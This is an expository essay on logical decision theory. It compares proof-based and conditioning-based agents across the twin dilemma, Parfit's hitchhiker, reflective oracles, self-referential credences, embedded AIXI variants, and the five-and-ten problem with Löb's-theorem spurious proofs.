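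Here is a proof-based agent for the twin dilemma. The function payoff(x, y) gives what a player gets for playing x against y.

```
World():
    return payoff(Agent(), Agent())

Agent():
    for u in 3, 2, 1, 0:
        for a in cooperate, defect:
            if Peano arithmetic proves, in at most N steps,
               "if Agent() = a, then World() = u":
                return a
    return defect
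```

In World(), the first call to Agent() is the agent's move and the second is its twin's. N is a large fixed limit that stops the search from running forever. The agent starts with the highest payoff in the table, works down, and acts on the first proof it finds.

As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent finds no proof that either action pays 3. If it found a proof that defecting pays 3, it would defect, its twin would too, and the payoff would be 1, so the proved statement would be false. If it found a proof that cooperating pays 3, both would cooperate and get 2, so that statement would also be false.

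At a payoff of 2, the agent first looks for a proof about cooperation and finds an easy one. If Agent() returns "cooperate", both calls in World() return "cooperate", and payoff(cooperate, cooperate) is 2. The agent therefore cooperates without working out the payoff from defection.

The search produces an implication rather than a probability, but ordinary conditioning can give the same results. A logically omniscient agent that gave both outputs some probability would be certain of "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", so each payoff would have probability 1 conditional on the matching output. This also works when the payoff depends on chance. With the 90% twin, World() can return the average payoff, and the agent can then prove that cooperating yields 1.8.

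The order of the search matters because an agent that collects proofs about every action before comparing them may find a spurious proof. This is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, but it is available only because the agent does not take that action.

### Cutting and forgetting

Using a graph for a logical node requires deciding what to do with facts the agent has already observed, a question that never arises for CDT. *Operationalizing FDT*, a March 2026 post by Vivek Hebbar, discusses this question using Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take a hitchhiker dying in the desert to town only if she predicts that the hitchhiker will pay her on arrival. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. F is now the answer to "does my algorithm pay?", and it is upstream of the rescue because the driver's prediction depends on it.

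By the time the hitchhiker has to decide, they can see that they are in town, and that fact is downstream of F. In CDT, whatever lies downstream of an act is still in the future, so there is nothing to forget. In a logical graph, one must choose whether the agent keeps such an observation or forgets it. Hebbar treats this as separate from the choice of whether to cut the arrows into F, which gives four possible operations:

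| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: cut, then condition | Option 2: cut and forget, then condition |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3: just condition | Option 4: forget, then condition |

Suppose the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. An agent that keeps the observation knows it has been rescued, so it ends up with 999 if it pays and 1,000 if it refuses. It therefore refuses under options 1 and 3. An agent that forgets the observation expects about 989 (0.99 × 999) from paying and 10 (0.01 × 1,000) from refusing, so it pays under options 2 and 4.

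Option 3 is EDT. Option 4 is also ordinary conditioning, since the agent applies the usual ratio formula to the beliefs it has left after forgetting. Options 1 and 2 add a cut, which can make a difference only if F has incoming arrows that link it to something the agent cares about. So the columns differ in whether the agent is updateless, and only the difference between the rows bears on the reduction claim.

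Hebbar is undecided between options 2 and 4, which disagree about logical XOR blackmail. In this problem, the agent has proved that it will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money is not logically upstream of dying, so an agent that cuts sees no benefit in burning it and keeps it. An agent that only conditions burns the money because, given that it does so, it will live. Hebbar doubts that the case can arise for the kind of agent the post recommends, which never updates on observations. Such an agent would have to prove the link by logic alone, and it is hard to see how it could do so if burning the money had no logical influence on dying.

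Cutting and forgetting both presuppose that some logical facts are upstream of others. Hebbar proposes to define "upstream" through conditional independence, the idea behind ordinary causal graphs. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them gives you no information about the other. For example, the acts of two imperfect copies are correlated, but once you know what their shared algorithm outputs, learning that one copy slipped doesn't help you predict whether the other did, as you would expect if both acts depend on F.

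These patterns do not fully determine the arrows. A chain from one copy's act through F to the other copy's act has the same independences as a fork starting at F, but only the chain has an arrow into F to cut. Hebbar accepts this and hopes that realistic graphs contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong directions.

A more serious difficulty is that the patterns disappear once the agent knows the answers, because a statement with probability 1 is independent of everything. The agent therefore needs the beliefs it had before it worked the answers out. It might rewind its own reasoning or, if it is a logical inductor, go back to its probabilities at an earlier step. But those earlier beliefs already include joint probabilities for F and the outcomes. If each value of F had a nonzero probability at that point, the agent can use ordinary conditioning and needs the graph only to decide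 what to cut.

Hebbar also proposes a measure of dependence that needs no artificial ignorance. It counts two statements as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, which roughly means that the proofs share some structure. Hebbar would extend this to heuristic arguments, since people can be confident of mathematical statements without proving them. A commenter pointed out that this seems to capture only positive dependence, because proving one statement can make another easier to prove but not harder. The measure also compares the lengths of arguments and gives no probabilities that conditioning could match.

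For now, Hebbar's practical advice is to guess the graph by intuition and then revise it until the independences fit.

### Alternatives to impossible suppositions

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor doubts that anyone will find a good theory of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. Taylor's example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. If the robot still believes it could have taken action Y, it seems to believe in a possible world where A returns Y, but no such world exists.

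One response is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot was uncertain which action it would take when it chose, and it worked out which consequences were guaranteed given each action, reading "if I take X, then Q" as a material implication. Taylor notes that proof-based UDT does essentially this. Conditioning can therefore match it in the same way, provided the robot gives the action nonzero probability.

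These implications stop being useful once the robot has worked out that A returns X, because every statement that begins "if I take Y" is then true by default. So an agent's possible conclusions about an action depend on how much reasoning it has done, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Taylor considers this the main problem with nonrealism.

A commenter on the post thought that conditional probabilities would express nonrealism better than material implications do. Even with this change, the alternative would not be ordinary conditioning, because the commenter rejected the ratio formula as a definition of conditional probability. The commenter thought that conditional probabilities defined this way behave too much like material implications, and that conditional probability should be basic rather than calculated from unconditional probabilities. Taylor and the commenter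 also disagreed about conditioning on the agent's policy. The commenter held that treating an agent as a function from observations to actions already assumes counterfactuals, since the function covers observations the agent never makes. Taylor replied that a statement about the function's output can still be the antecedent of a plain conditional, like one that begins "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy".

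Taylor came to prefer a second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. On this view, if the robot had been disposed to take Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program B, and it would not have seen A. We then don't have to imagine a program returning something it doesn't return, but we do have to imagine a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

One could also use ordinary conditional probabilities here. The agent would need a prior over worlds that contain different programs, and it would condition on having a certain policy. Taylor expects this approach to have a lot in common with EDT. But even an exact match with EDT would not establish the reduction claim, because that claim is about an agent that knows its own algorithm, and here the agent gives up that knowledge whenever it considers a policy other than its own.

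The twin dilemma shows why this can change the answer. Suppose the agent runs A, which cooperates. To consider defecting, the agent supposes that it runs B, which defects. If it knows only that its twin has the same code, then the twin also runs B and defects, and the payoff is 1. But if the agent has read the twin's code and seen that it is A, the twin still cooperates, and defecting appears to yield 3.

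Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea for this reason. They consider an agent that asks "what if I used a different decision function?" Predictors have modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep their forecasts consistent with its act, the agent would have to make the same impossible supposition, imagining that they forecast as if its actual function behaved like the different one.

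Another problem is determining which worlds contain the alternative program. The same commenter imagined an agent that has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A program that would go right despite that experience is peculiar, and the worlds in which somebody wrote it may be peculiar too. If going right yields 100 in most of those worlds, the agent will go right and get 5. Taylor answered that supposing a payoff-maximising program goes right is stranger still, and that it makes more sense to suppose the agent is a different kind of program. The commenter found this more persuasive than the original post but still expected the problem to arise.

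One can reduce the strangeness by imagining the program most similar to A that returns Y in this situation, which is a copy of A with a single exception added. Taylor regards this as one version of the approach, but warns that someone could devise a problem that penalises agents for such exceptions.

### Impossible suppositions and identical algorithms

Several of Wolfgang Schwarz's objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* concern what it means to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, however absurd. If supposing a false output works the same way, everything follows from it. In Newcomb's problem, supposing that FDT outputs two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

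Surgery on a graph avoids this because the agent recomputes only what lies downstream of the new value in the graph, not all of its logical consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting scenario to notes on scratch paper, which may leave out almost everything. The difficulty is then in drawing the graph, because whoever draws it decides which consequences count.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's beliefs under such a supposition still obey the rules of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, but arithmetic entails what the algorithm really outputs, and hence that the supposition is false. The rules require an agent to be certain of whatever follows from its certainties, so an agent that is certain of both arithmetic and the supposition breaks them.

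If this is right, it counts against the reduction claim. Whenever the ratio formula gives an answer, it preserves consistency with the rules of probability, so an operation that breaks those rules can't be the same as ordinary conditioning. The two can coincide only if the agent is initially uncertain which output its algorithm gives, and an agent that knows its algorithm and everything that follows from it is not uncertain about this.

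It is also unclear what else changes when one supposes that FDT has a different output. FDT's output for one problem is a general fact about a function, and Schwarz asks whether one can change it while holding fixed the outputs for other problems. If not, an agent might choose an act because of its advantages in a quite different situation. Even within a single problem, the supposition can have surprising consequences. In Schwarz's example, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were not to have children, they would probably never have been born. They prefer a miserable existence to none, so FDT's recommendation is to have children.

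Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That statement is contingent, and an agent can condition on it unless it is already certain that the statement is false. The agent's beliefs may also link being that kind of agent with what a good predictor has forecast, so conditioning can update its beliefs about the forecast without supposing anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about predictors of the agent's real function applies to agents that hold fixed what the predictor modelled, as the agent that has read its twin's code does.

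Yudkowsky and Soares regard the whole difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may already have deduced its own output.

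In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection, that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omit it whenever an ordinary one would show it. If the sign means the same in both countries, the two calculators compute different functions. If the foreign country uses it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function and only write the answers differently. The machines' physical workings don't settle which description is right, yet FDT's advice seems to depend on whether another system shares the agent's algorithm.

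Supporters of FDT agree that there is a deep question about which physical processes carry out a given computation, but reply that FDT did not create it. The calculator example can also be answered more directly, because an arrow in a graph can stand for any rule, including "do the opposite of F". If a twin always does the opposite of what the agent's algorithm outputs, surgery gives a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, whether or not one calls the twin's algorithm the same. The agent only needs to know how the twin's act depends on F. Rough copies are harder, because the graph then needs a number such as 90%, and there is no agreed method for deriving it by comparing the two programs.

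Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concede that they have no full theory of counterlogicals (statements about what would hold if a logical or mathematical falsehood were true) or of similarity between algorithms. They accept that FDT needs a better-developed account of both unless someone finds another way to specify it. They argue, however, that what depends on the agent's output is clear in every problem they discuss, and that any acceptable theory will make exact copies of a function vary together.

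That requirement is enough to settle the twin dilemma, and ordinary conditioning meets it without a theory of similarity. An agent that is certain it faces an exact copy assigns zero probability to worlds where the two behave differently, so conditioning on its own output also fixes the twin's output. Instead of a theory of similarity, the agent needs coherent probabilities for the output of the algorithm it is running.

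## Can an agent have consistent beliefs about its own algorithm and all that follows from it?

The reduction claim is about an agent that knows its own algorithm and everything that follows from it. Such an agent needs a complete description of itself, which is easy to supply. It also needs probabilities that stay consistent when it applies them to that description, and these are hard to keep consistent once the agent's choice depends on them.

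### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

A program can work out its own full text without containing an endless series of copies within copies, by using one piece of text twice. The programmer writes an instruction that ends in a blank: "Take the text in quotation marks, fill its blank with a quoted copy of itself, and examine the result: ___". The programmer then fills the blank with a quoted copy of the whole instruction. When the program runs, it fills the blank in the quoted text and gets the exact text of the running program.

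Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this trick to any computation a program might perform on its own text. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that the theorem also lets two programs have access to each other's source code. FDT relies on this kind of self-description. Arbital's open problems include how to formulate a logical decision theory for an agent with only partial knowledge of its algorithm.

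The diagonal lemma does the same for sentences of arithmetic. As with programs, one can code formulas as numbers, so a formula about numbers can also be about formulas. Let F be any property the language can express, and let D(x) be the formula "putting the number x into formula number x gives a sentence with property F". Let d be the number of this formula. Then D(d) is about the sentence you get by putting d into formula number d, which is D(d) itself. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that D(d) is true if and only if D(d) has property F.

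### Two kinds of self-reference

The statement "My algorithm outputs a" refers to the agent but is not paradoxical. If the algorithm halts, it has one output, and Peano arithmetic proves which one. An agent can be certain of the right answer without contradicting itself.

A sentence about its own probability is different. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, discusses this one:

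π: The probability of π is less than 1/2.

If "probability" means the agent's own credence, or degree of belief, then an agent that knows its own credences can't consistently assign any credence to π. If its credence is 1/2 or more, π is false. The agent is then certain that π is false, so its credence must be 0. If its credence is below 1/2, π is true and the agent is certain of that, so its credence must be 1.

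This argument assumes that the agent obeys the rules of probability and is certain of its own credences, a principle called introspection. It also assumes that the agent is certain that π is equivalent to the statement about π's probability, but the diagonal lemma makes that equivalence a theorem.

Giving up introspection removes the contradiction but leaves the agent badly calibrated. An agent is calibrated, roughly, when its credence in claims of a certain type matches how often such claims are true (Mahtani 2014, *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*). If an agent gives a credence of 0.3 to each of a hundred sentences like π, all hundred are true, and if it gives each 0.7, none of them is. No credence from 0 to 1 matches the frequency it produces.

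Campbell-Moore considers two ways to ban such sentences. One is a hierarchy of languages, each able to describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. The other treats "the probability that" as an operator, like "not", instead of as a predicate that applies to sentences. Neither approach can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", because it generalises over all sentences. People can also refer to themselves by accident. For example, a candidate named Smith might announce a low credence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that Smith will be the next prime minister.

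### Choices that depend on the agent's own probabilities

An agent can run into the same problem without any unusual sentences. Let P be its probability function, and suppose that it runs this program:

```
Contrary():
    if P("Contrary() = a") < 1/2:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

"Contrary outputs a" is true exactly when its probability is below 1/2, so it behaves just like π, even though it looks like an ordinary statement about a program.

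We can also use Contrary to prove that no ordinary program can compute logically omniscient probabilities. Suppose a program that always halts computes P, and P assigns 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every statement Peano arithmetic refutes. Then Contrary also halts, and its output is provable in Peano arithmetic. If it outputs a, then P("Contrary() = a") is 1, so it outputs b. If it outputs b, then that probability is 0, so it outputs a. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

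Contrary is perverse, but an agent that only wants the best outcome can behave the same way. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent stays in Damascus if it thinks Death is probably elsewhere. It is certain that Death has predicted its choice correctly, so its probability that Death is in Damascus equals its probability that it will stay. It therefore stays if it thinks it probably won't. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the problem with Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic and have each other's source code. If they could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. The players also can't predict each other by running each other's programs, because both programs would then run forever.

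An agent that conditions on its own output also bases its choice on its probability function P, because the ratio formula uses P(o and a) and P(a). In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this causes no problem, since P($1,000,000 | one-box) is 1 for every positive probability of one-boxing. In general, though, the agent needs a fixed point, meaning probabilities that accurately describe the choice they lead to.

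### Giving up precision, introspection or the rules of probability

Michael Caie uses the conflict over π to argue against *probabilism*, the view that rational credences must obey the rules of probability. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie argues that the usual defences of probabilism, from accuracy, Dutch books and calibration, fail when adapted to sentences like π.

The most accurate credences can break the rules of probability. We can measure an agent's inaccuracy by adding up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. If the agent's credence in π is 1/2, π is false and contributes 0.25. Its negation is then true, so a credence of 1 in the negation contributes nothing, and the total is 0.25. Every other pair of credences has a higher total. But these two credences add up to 1.5, and the rules of probability require them to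 add up to 1. The best pair that obeys the rules is 1/2 and 1/2, with a total of 0.5. If accuracy takes priority here, the agent must abandon the rules that make the ratio formula a sensible guide.

Campbell-Moore keeps the rules and revises the introspection principle so that if it is *true* that a sentence has at least a certain probability, the agent is certain that it does. This truth predicate is modelled on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which neither the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") nor its negation counts as true. The revised principle is consistent, but some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1. If "my algorithm outputs a" were one of them, the agent would have no definite probability to divide by when conditioning on it.

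A proposal by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász keeps definite probabilities and slightly weakens the agent's knowledge of them. As MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) puts it, a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own subjective probability function. The principle, for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, is:

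if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Whenever the agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. An exact principle would also require the converse, but *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that requiring both leads to a contradiction.

Under the weaker principle, P(π) must be exactly 1/2. If it were higher, the agent would be certain of that and would give π probability 0. If it were lower, the agent would give π probability 1. At exactly 1/2, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, but it is never certain which side of 1/2 the value is on, so it can give probability 1/2 to the value being slightly below 1/2.

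The proof that such a P exists applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the set of all consistent probability assignments that give 1 to every theorem of a chosen axiom system. Each assignment P′ corresponds to the set of assignments that describe P′ correctly in the sense of the principle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute it.

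P also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, even though it does. A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, proves a similar limit. Campbell-Moore points out that P can be certain that some number has a property while giving probability 0 to such a number being in any given finite list. Similarly, the agent gives probability 1/2 to "for some n, my probability for π is more than 1/n below 1/2", but gives probability 0 to this for each particular n.

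For decision theory, the more important problem is that these beliefs can be consistent and still lead to bad choices. In the discussion of the announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a commenter imagined a choice between B, which pays 5, and A, which pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if it is true. G is true if and only if its probability is below 0.1. As with π, the agent must give G a probability of exactly 0.1, so A appears to be worth 9. Yet a P that satisfies the principle can give G a probability above 50% conditional on A, which makes A worth less than 5, so the agent takes B.

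Another commenter explained that the principle doesn't have to hold conditional on an act the agent rejects, and that requiring this would bring back a contradiction. In the supposed situation, an agent that knew its own probabilities accurately would see that they favour B, so it would not have chosen A.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the conflict by making some behaviour random. They use an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it cannot compute. The best-known example, a halting oracle, determines whether any ordinary program will finish. It doesn't help here because the agents to be predicted also use the oracle, so they are not ordinary programs.

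A *reflective* oracle takes queries about programs that consult that same oracle. Each query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returned 1 in 70% of cases, the program would output 1 in only 30%, so the oracle should always have returned 0. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for all such programs at once. The oracle makes the act itself random, so a credence of 1/2 is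 calibrated, whereas Christiano and co-authors' P gives probability 1/2 to an act that is in fact settled.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose that action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75. A helper program outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0. When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

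These are CDT agents, however. Each evaluates an action by feeding it into a function that gives the outcome of every action, while holding the other players' choices fixed, so it would defect in the twin dilemma. Reflective oracles therefore show that agents can consistently predict themselves and each other, but not that an agent should evaluate actions by conditioning. In the $20 example, the agent gives action 1 probability 0, so the ratio formula is undefined for that action.

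### Every truth, or every theorem?

Knowing "everything that follows" could mean knowing every truth of arithmetic. A probability function P that gives 1 to each true sentence and 0 to each false one is consistent. But Tarski's undefinability theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so P cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. An algorithm that relied on P would therefore not be a program that arithmetic can describe. Adding a symbol for P to the language doesn't help. If P gave 1 to exactly the true sentences of this larger language, "has probability 1" would be a truth predicate for that language, which would lead to the liar paradox.

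On the other reading, the agent is certain of every theorem of a fixed axiom system, such as Peano arithmetic. Christiano and co-authors' P meets this standard, though it describes its own probabilities slightly imprecisely. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any such system leaves some truths unproved, including that certain programs never halt. But it proves the output of every ordinary program that halts, which is enough for the agent to know what such a program will do.

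An algorithm that consults P itself is not an ordinary program. If Contrary consults Christiano and co-authors' P, the probability it looks up is exactly 1/2. Contrary then outputs b, because 1/2 is not below 1/2. But P assigns that output a probability of only 1/2, so the agent knows every theorem and its own program text but not its own output.

The reduction claim therefore makes sense only on the second reading, and only for an idealised reasoner. That reasoner cannot be an ordinary program that always finishes computing its probabilities, because the argument from Contrary shows that no such program is certain of every theorem. Computable reasoners fall short of this ideal, but logical inductors can still assign sensible probabilities to sentences like π, according to *Logical Induction* (2016).

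### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Recent work examines what an agent can learn by observing its own actions, without assuming that it knows its algorithm from the start. Much of this work builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment.

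*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one sequence to predict. Joint AIXI evaluates an action by conditioning on it, which raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted it. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of EDT. The ratio formula is always defined here because the agent's prior gives every finite history a positive probability.

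The answer may be wrong, though. In Wyeth and Hutter's test case, actions and observations are bits, and each observation repeats the action before it. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the whole run of correct observations, given those actions, falls towards 0 as the run gets longer. Ordinary AIXI's prior keeps this probability above a fixed positive level.

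The proof uses adversarially chosen actions. Joint AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply to it, but nobody knows whether it would ever take such actions. The problem can be partly fixed by rescaling the prior, which leaves some probability for the sequence of symbols ending. If the probabilities of the next symbol are made to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments with randomness is an open question.

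*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) obtains stronger results by ensuring that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about itself. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Suppose that in one universe the agent and its twin both cooperate, and in another both defect. Conditioning on cooperation eliminates the second universe and leaves a payoff of 2, while conditioning on defection leaves a payoff of 1. Meulemans and colleagues remark that such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. This behavior is close to the LDT principle, and it results from ordinary conditioning.

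This depends on beliefs that link the agent's policy to its environment. If the two are independent under the prior, as in an earlier design called Self-AIXI, the agent's action provides no evidence about the environment, so the agent has no reason to expect its twin to choose the same action.

Meulemans and colleagues make two assumptions. The agent must give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty, since otherwise some conditional probabilities would be undefined. The agent can do this by including among its hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random. It must also give some weight to the universe it is in, which is difficult because that universe contains an agent using these same beliefs. They satisfy the second requirement with reflective oracles and also with a new universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses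 can query. Given both assumptions, they prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own actions.

These agents do not quite test the reduction claim. They condition on one action at a time, not on a statement about the output of their whole algorithm. Meulemans and colleagues leave out FDT and a form of EDT that conditions on policies, partly because both are hard to formalise for long sequences of choices. The agents also start out uncertain about their own policy. As they learn it, the probability they assign to any action the policy never takes shrinks towards 0 but stays positive. The convergence theorem covers only histories that occur, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent is right about what would follow from the actions it has stopped taking.

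## What happens to conditional probability when an agent can deduce its own action?

The argument that logical conditioning is only ordinary conditioning assumed that the agent is logically omniscient and that it gives every output it considers a probability above 0. These two assumptions conflict for an ordinary program that halts, because the statement of what it outputs is a theorem. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know its own action. It then has to give every other action probability 0.

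If P(a) = 0, then P(o and a) = 0, so the ratio formula for P(o | a) gives 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A sufficiently accurate description of that world assigns probability zero to every action the agent will not take. Expected utility conditional on an action is therefore defined only for the action the agent will take, so evidential reasoning cannot identify the best action.

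Some agents avoid this problem. For example, Contrary, the program that outputs a only if it assigns that output a low probability, can stay uncertain of its own output while knowing every theorem. But this does not work for agents in general. Benson-Tilsen (2014) warns in *UDT with Known Search Order* that an agent with too much information about its own probabilities may deduce the expected utilities of some actions, and then deduce from them that it will not take others. This deduction should be easier when the choice is easier.

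### The five-and-ten problem under EDT

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, so a decision theory that gets this wrong must be flawed.

Suppose an EDT agent can work out what it will do, so that its beliefs about its choice have to be correct. Let q be its probability of taking the $10. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio formula gives the right values, $10 for one bill and $5 for the other. The agent therefore takes the $10, which makes q wrong, since it should have been 1. Only complete certainty can be correct, and under complete certainty one of the two values is missing. The agent still has to compare two numbers, so its program must put something in the gap. Suppose that it puts in 0:

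| Agent's belief | Value of taking the $5 | Value of taking the $10 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to take the $10 | 0 (arbitrary) | 10 | Takes the $10, so the belief is correct |
| Uncertain | 5 | 10 | Takes the $10, so the belief is wrong |
| Certain to take the $5 | 5 | 0 (arbitrary) | Takes the $5, so the belief is correct |

In the last row, "I take the $5" is a self-confirming belief. Because the agent is certain that it will leave the $10, it has no proper estimate of what taking the $10 is worth. It uses an arbitrary filler value instead, and any filler below 5 leads it to leave the $10. Thinking longer will not reveal a mistake, because all the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour are true.

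*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes both of these self-consistent states and observes that the bad one is extremely unstable. If the agent gave taking the $10 any positive probability, its conditional estimates would be perfect. The post bases its repair on this fact. It also explains that CDT avoids the problem because a CDT agent evaluates each action by imagining that something overrides its algorithm's output. The agent therefore always gets an estimate, and it takes the $10. The drawback is that when it imagines taking the $5, it also imagines a broken physical law, which might have strange consequences.

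Whether a small probability helps depends on where it comes from. In the reply to Demski's first Dutch book, cosmic rays made an agent take the worse action. Suppose that here they occasionally make the agent take the bill it would otherwise have left, and cause damage that costs $20 to repair. An agent that normally takes the $5 now gives taking the $10 a tiny positive probability. Conditional on taking the $10, though, it has almost certainly been damaged, so it expects $10 − $20 = −$10. It keeps taking the $5, even though the ratio formula is well defined. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which the agent would pay to have itself reset if it learned that it had taken the better action. They conclude that the undefined ratio is only part of the problem. Conditioning can also pick up misleading correlations between an action and its possible causes.

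People can make equally odd predictions about themselves without harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and says they would have to be blind to take the $5. The person still chooses well because this absurd prediction makes the $5 look bad, and an absurd prediction does harm only when it is about the better action.

### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

A proof-based agent does not divide by the probability of its action, so it might seem safe. Demski and Garrabrant show otherwise with this agent:

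```
World():
    return Agent()

Agent():
    search for a proof, for some x greater than y, of
        "if Agent() = 5 then World() = x, and
         if Agent() = 10 then World() = y"
    if the search finds one:
        return 5
    return 10
```

World() pays out whichever amount the agent takes. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. This is surprising because taking the $5 doesn't pay more, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default.

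The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the implication "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove the implication for every P, including statements it cannot settle.

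The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence, which the diagonal lemma provides. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P", and assume that the system proves "if P has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it also proves "L has a proof". Putting this together with L, it proves P.
2. The system can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then P has a proof".
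3. Combining this with the assumption, it proves "if L has a proof, then P".
4. That sentence is L, so L has a proof. By step 1, the system proves P.

Now let S be the sentence "if Agent() = 5 then World() = 5, and if Agent() = 10 then World() = 0". Its second half is what one would least like the agent to believe. It becomes provable as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. S has the form the agent is looking for, because 5 is greater than 0, so a long enough search finds it and the agent returns 5.
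2. World() then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S is true by default.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. S is true only because the agent leaves the $10, and the agent leaves the $10 because it has proved S. Making the agent uncertain about its situation often doesn't help. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95%.

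This agent arguably favours the $5 by design, since any suitable proof leads it there, so Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions yield, trying short proofs first, and takes the better action. It takes the $10, because the natural proof is very short. But this result depends on the world being simple. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, adds a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays $10. A natural proof must work through the calculation, but a spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent never reaches that part of the program, so it may now be shorter. The same post also describes a case where a separate program supplies the proofs and the agent only checks that they are valid. By searching for a self-fulfilling statement, that program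 can steer the agent to the $5 using only valid proofs.

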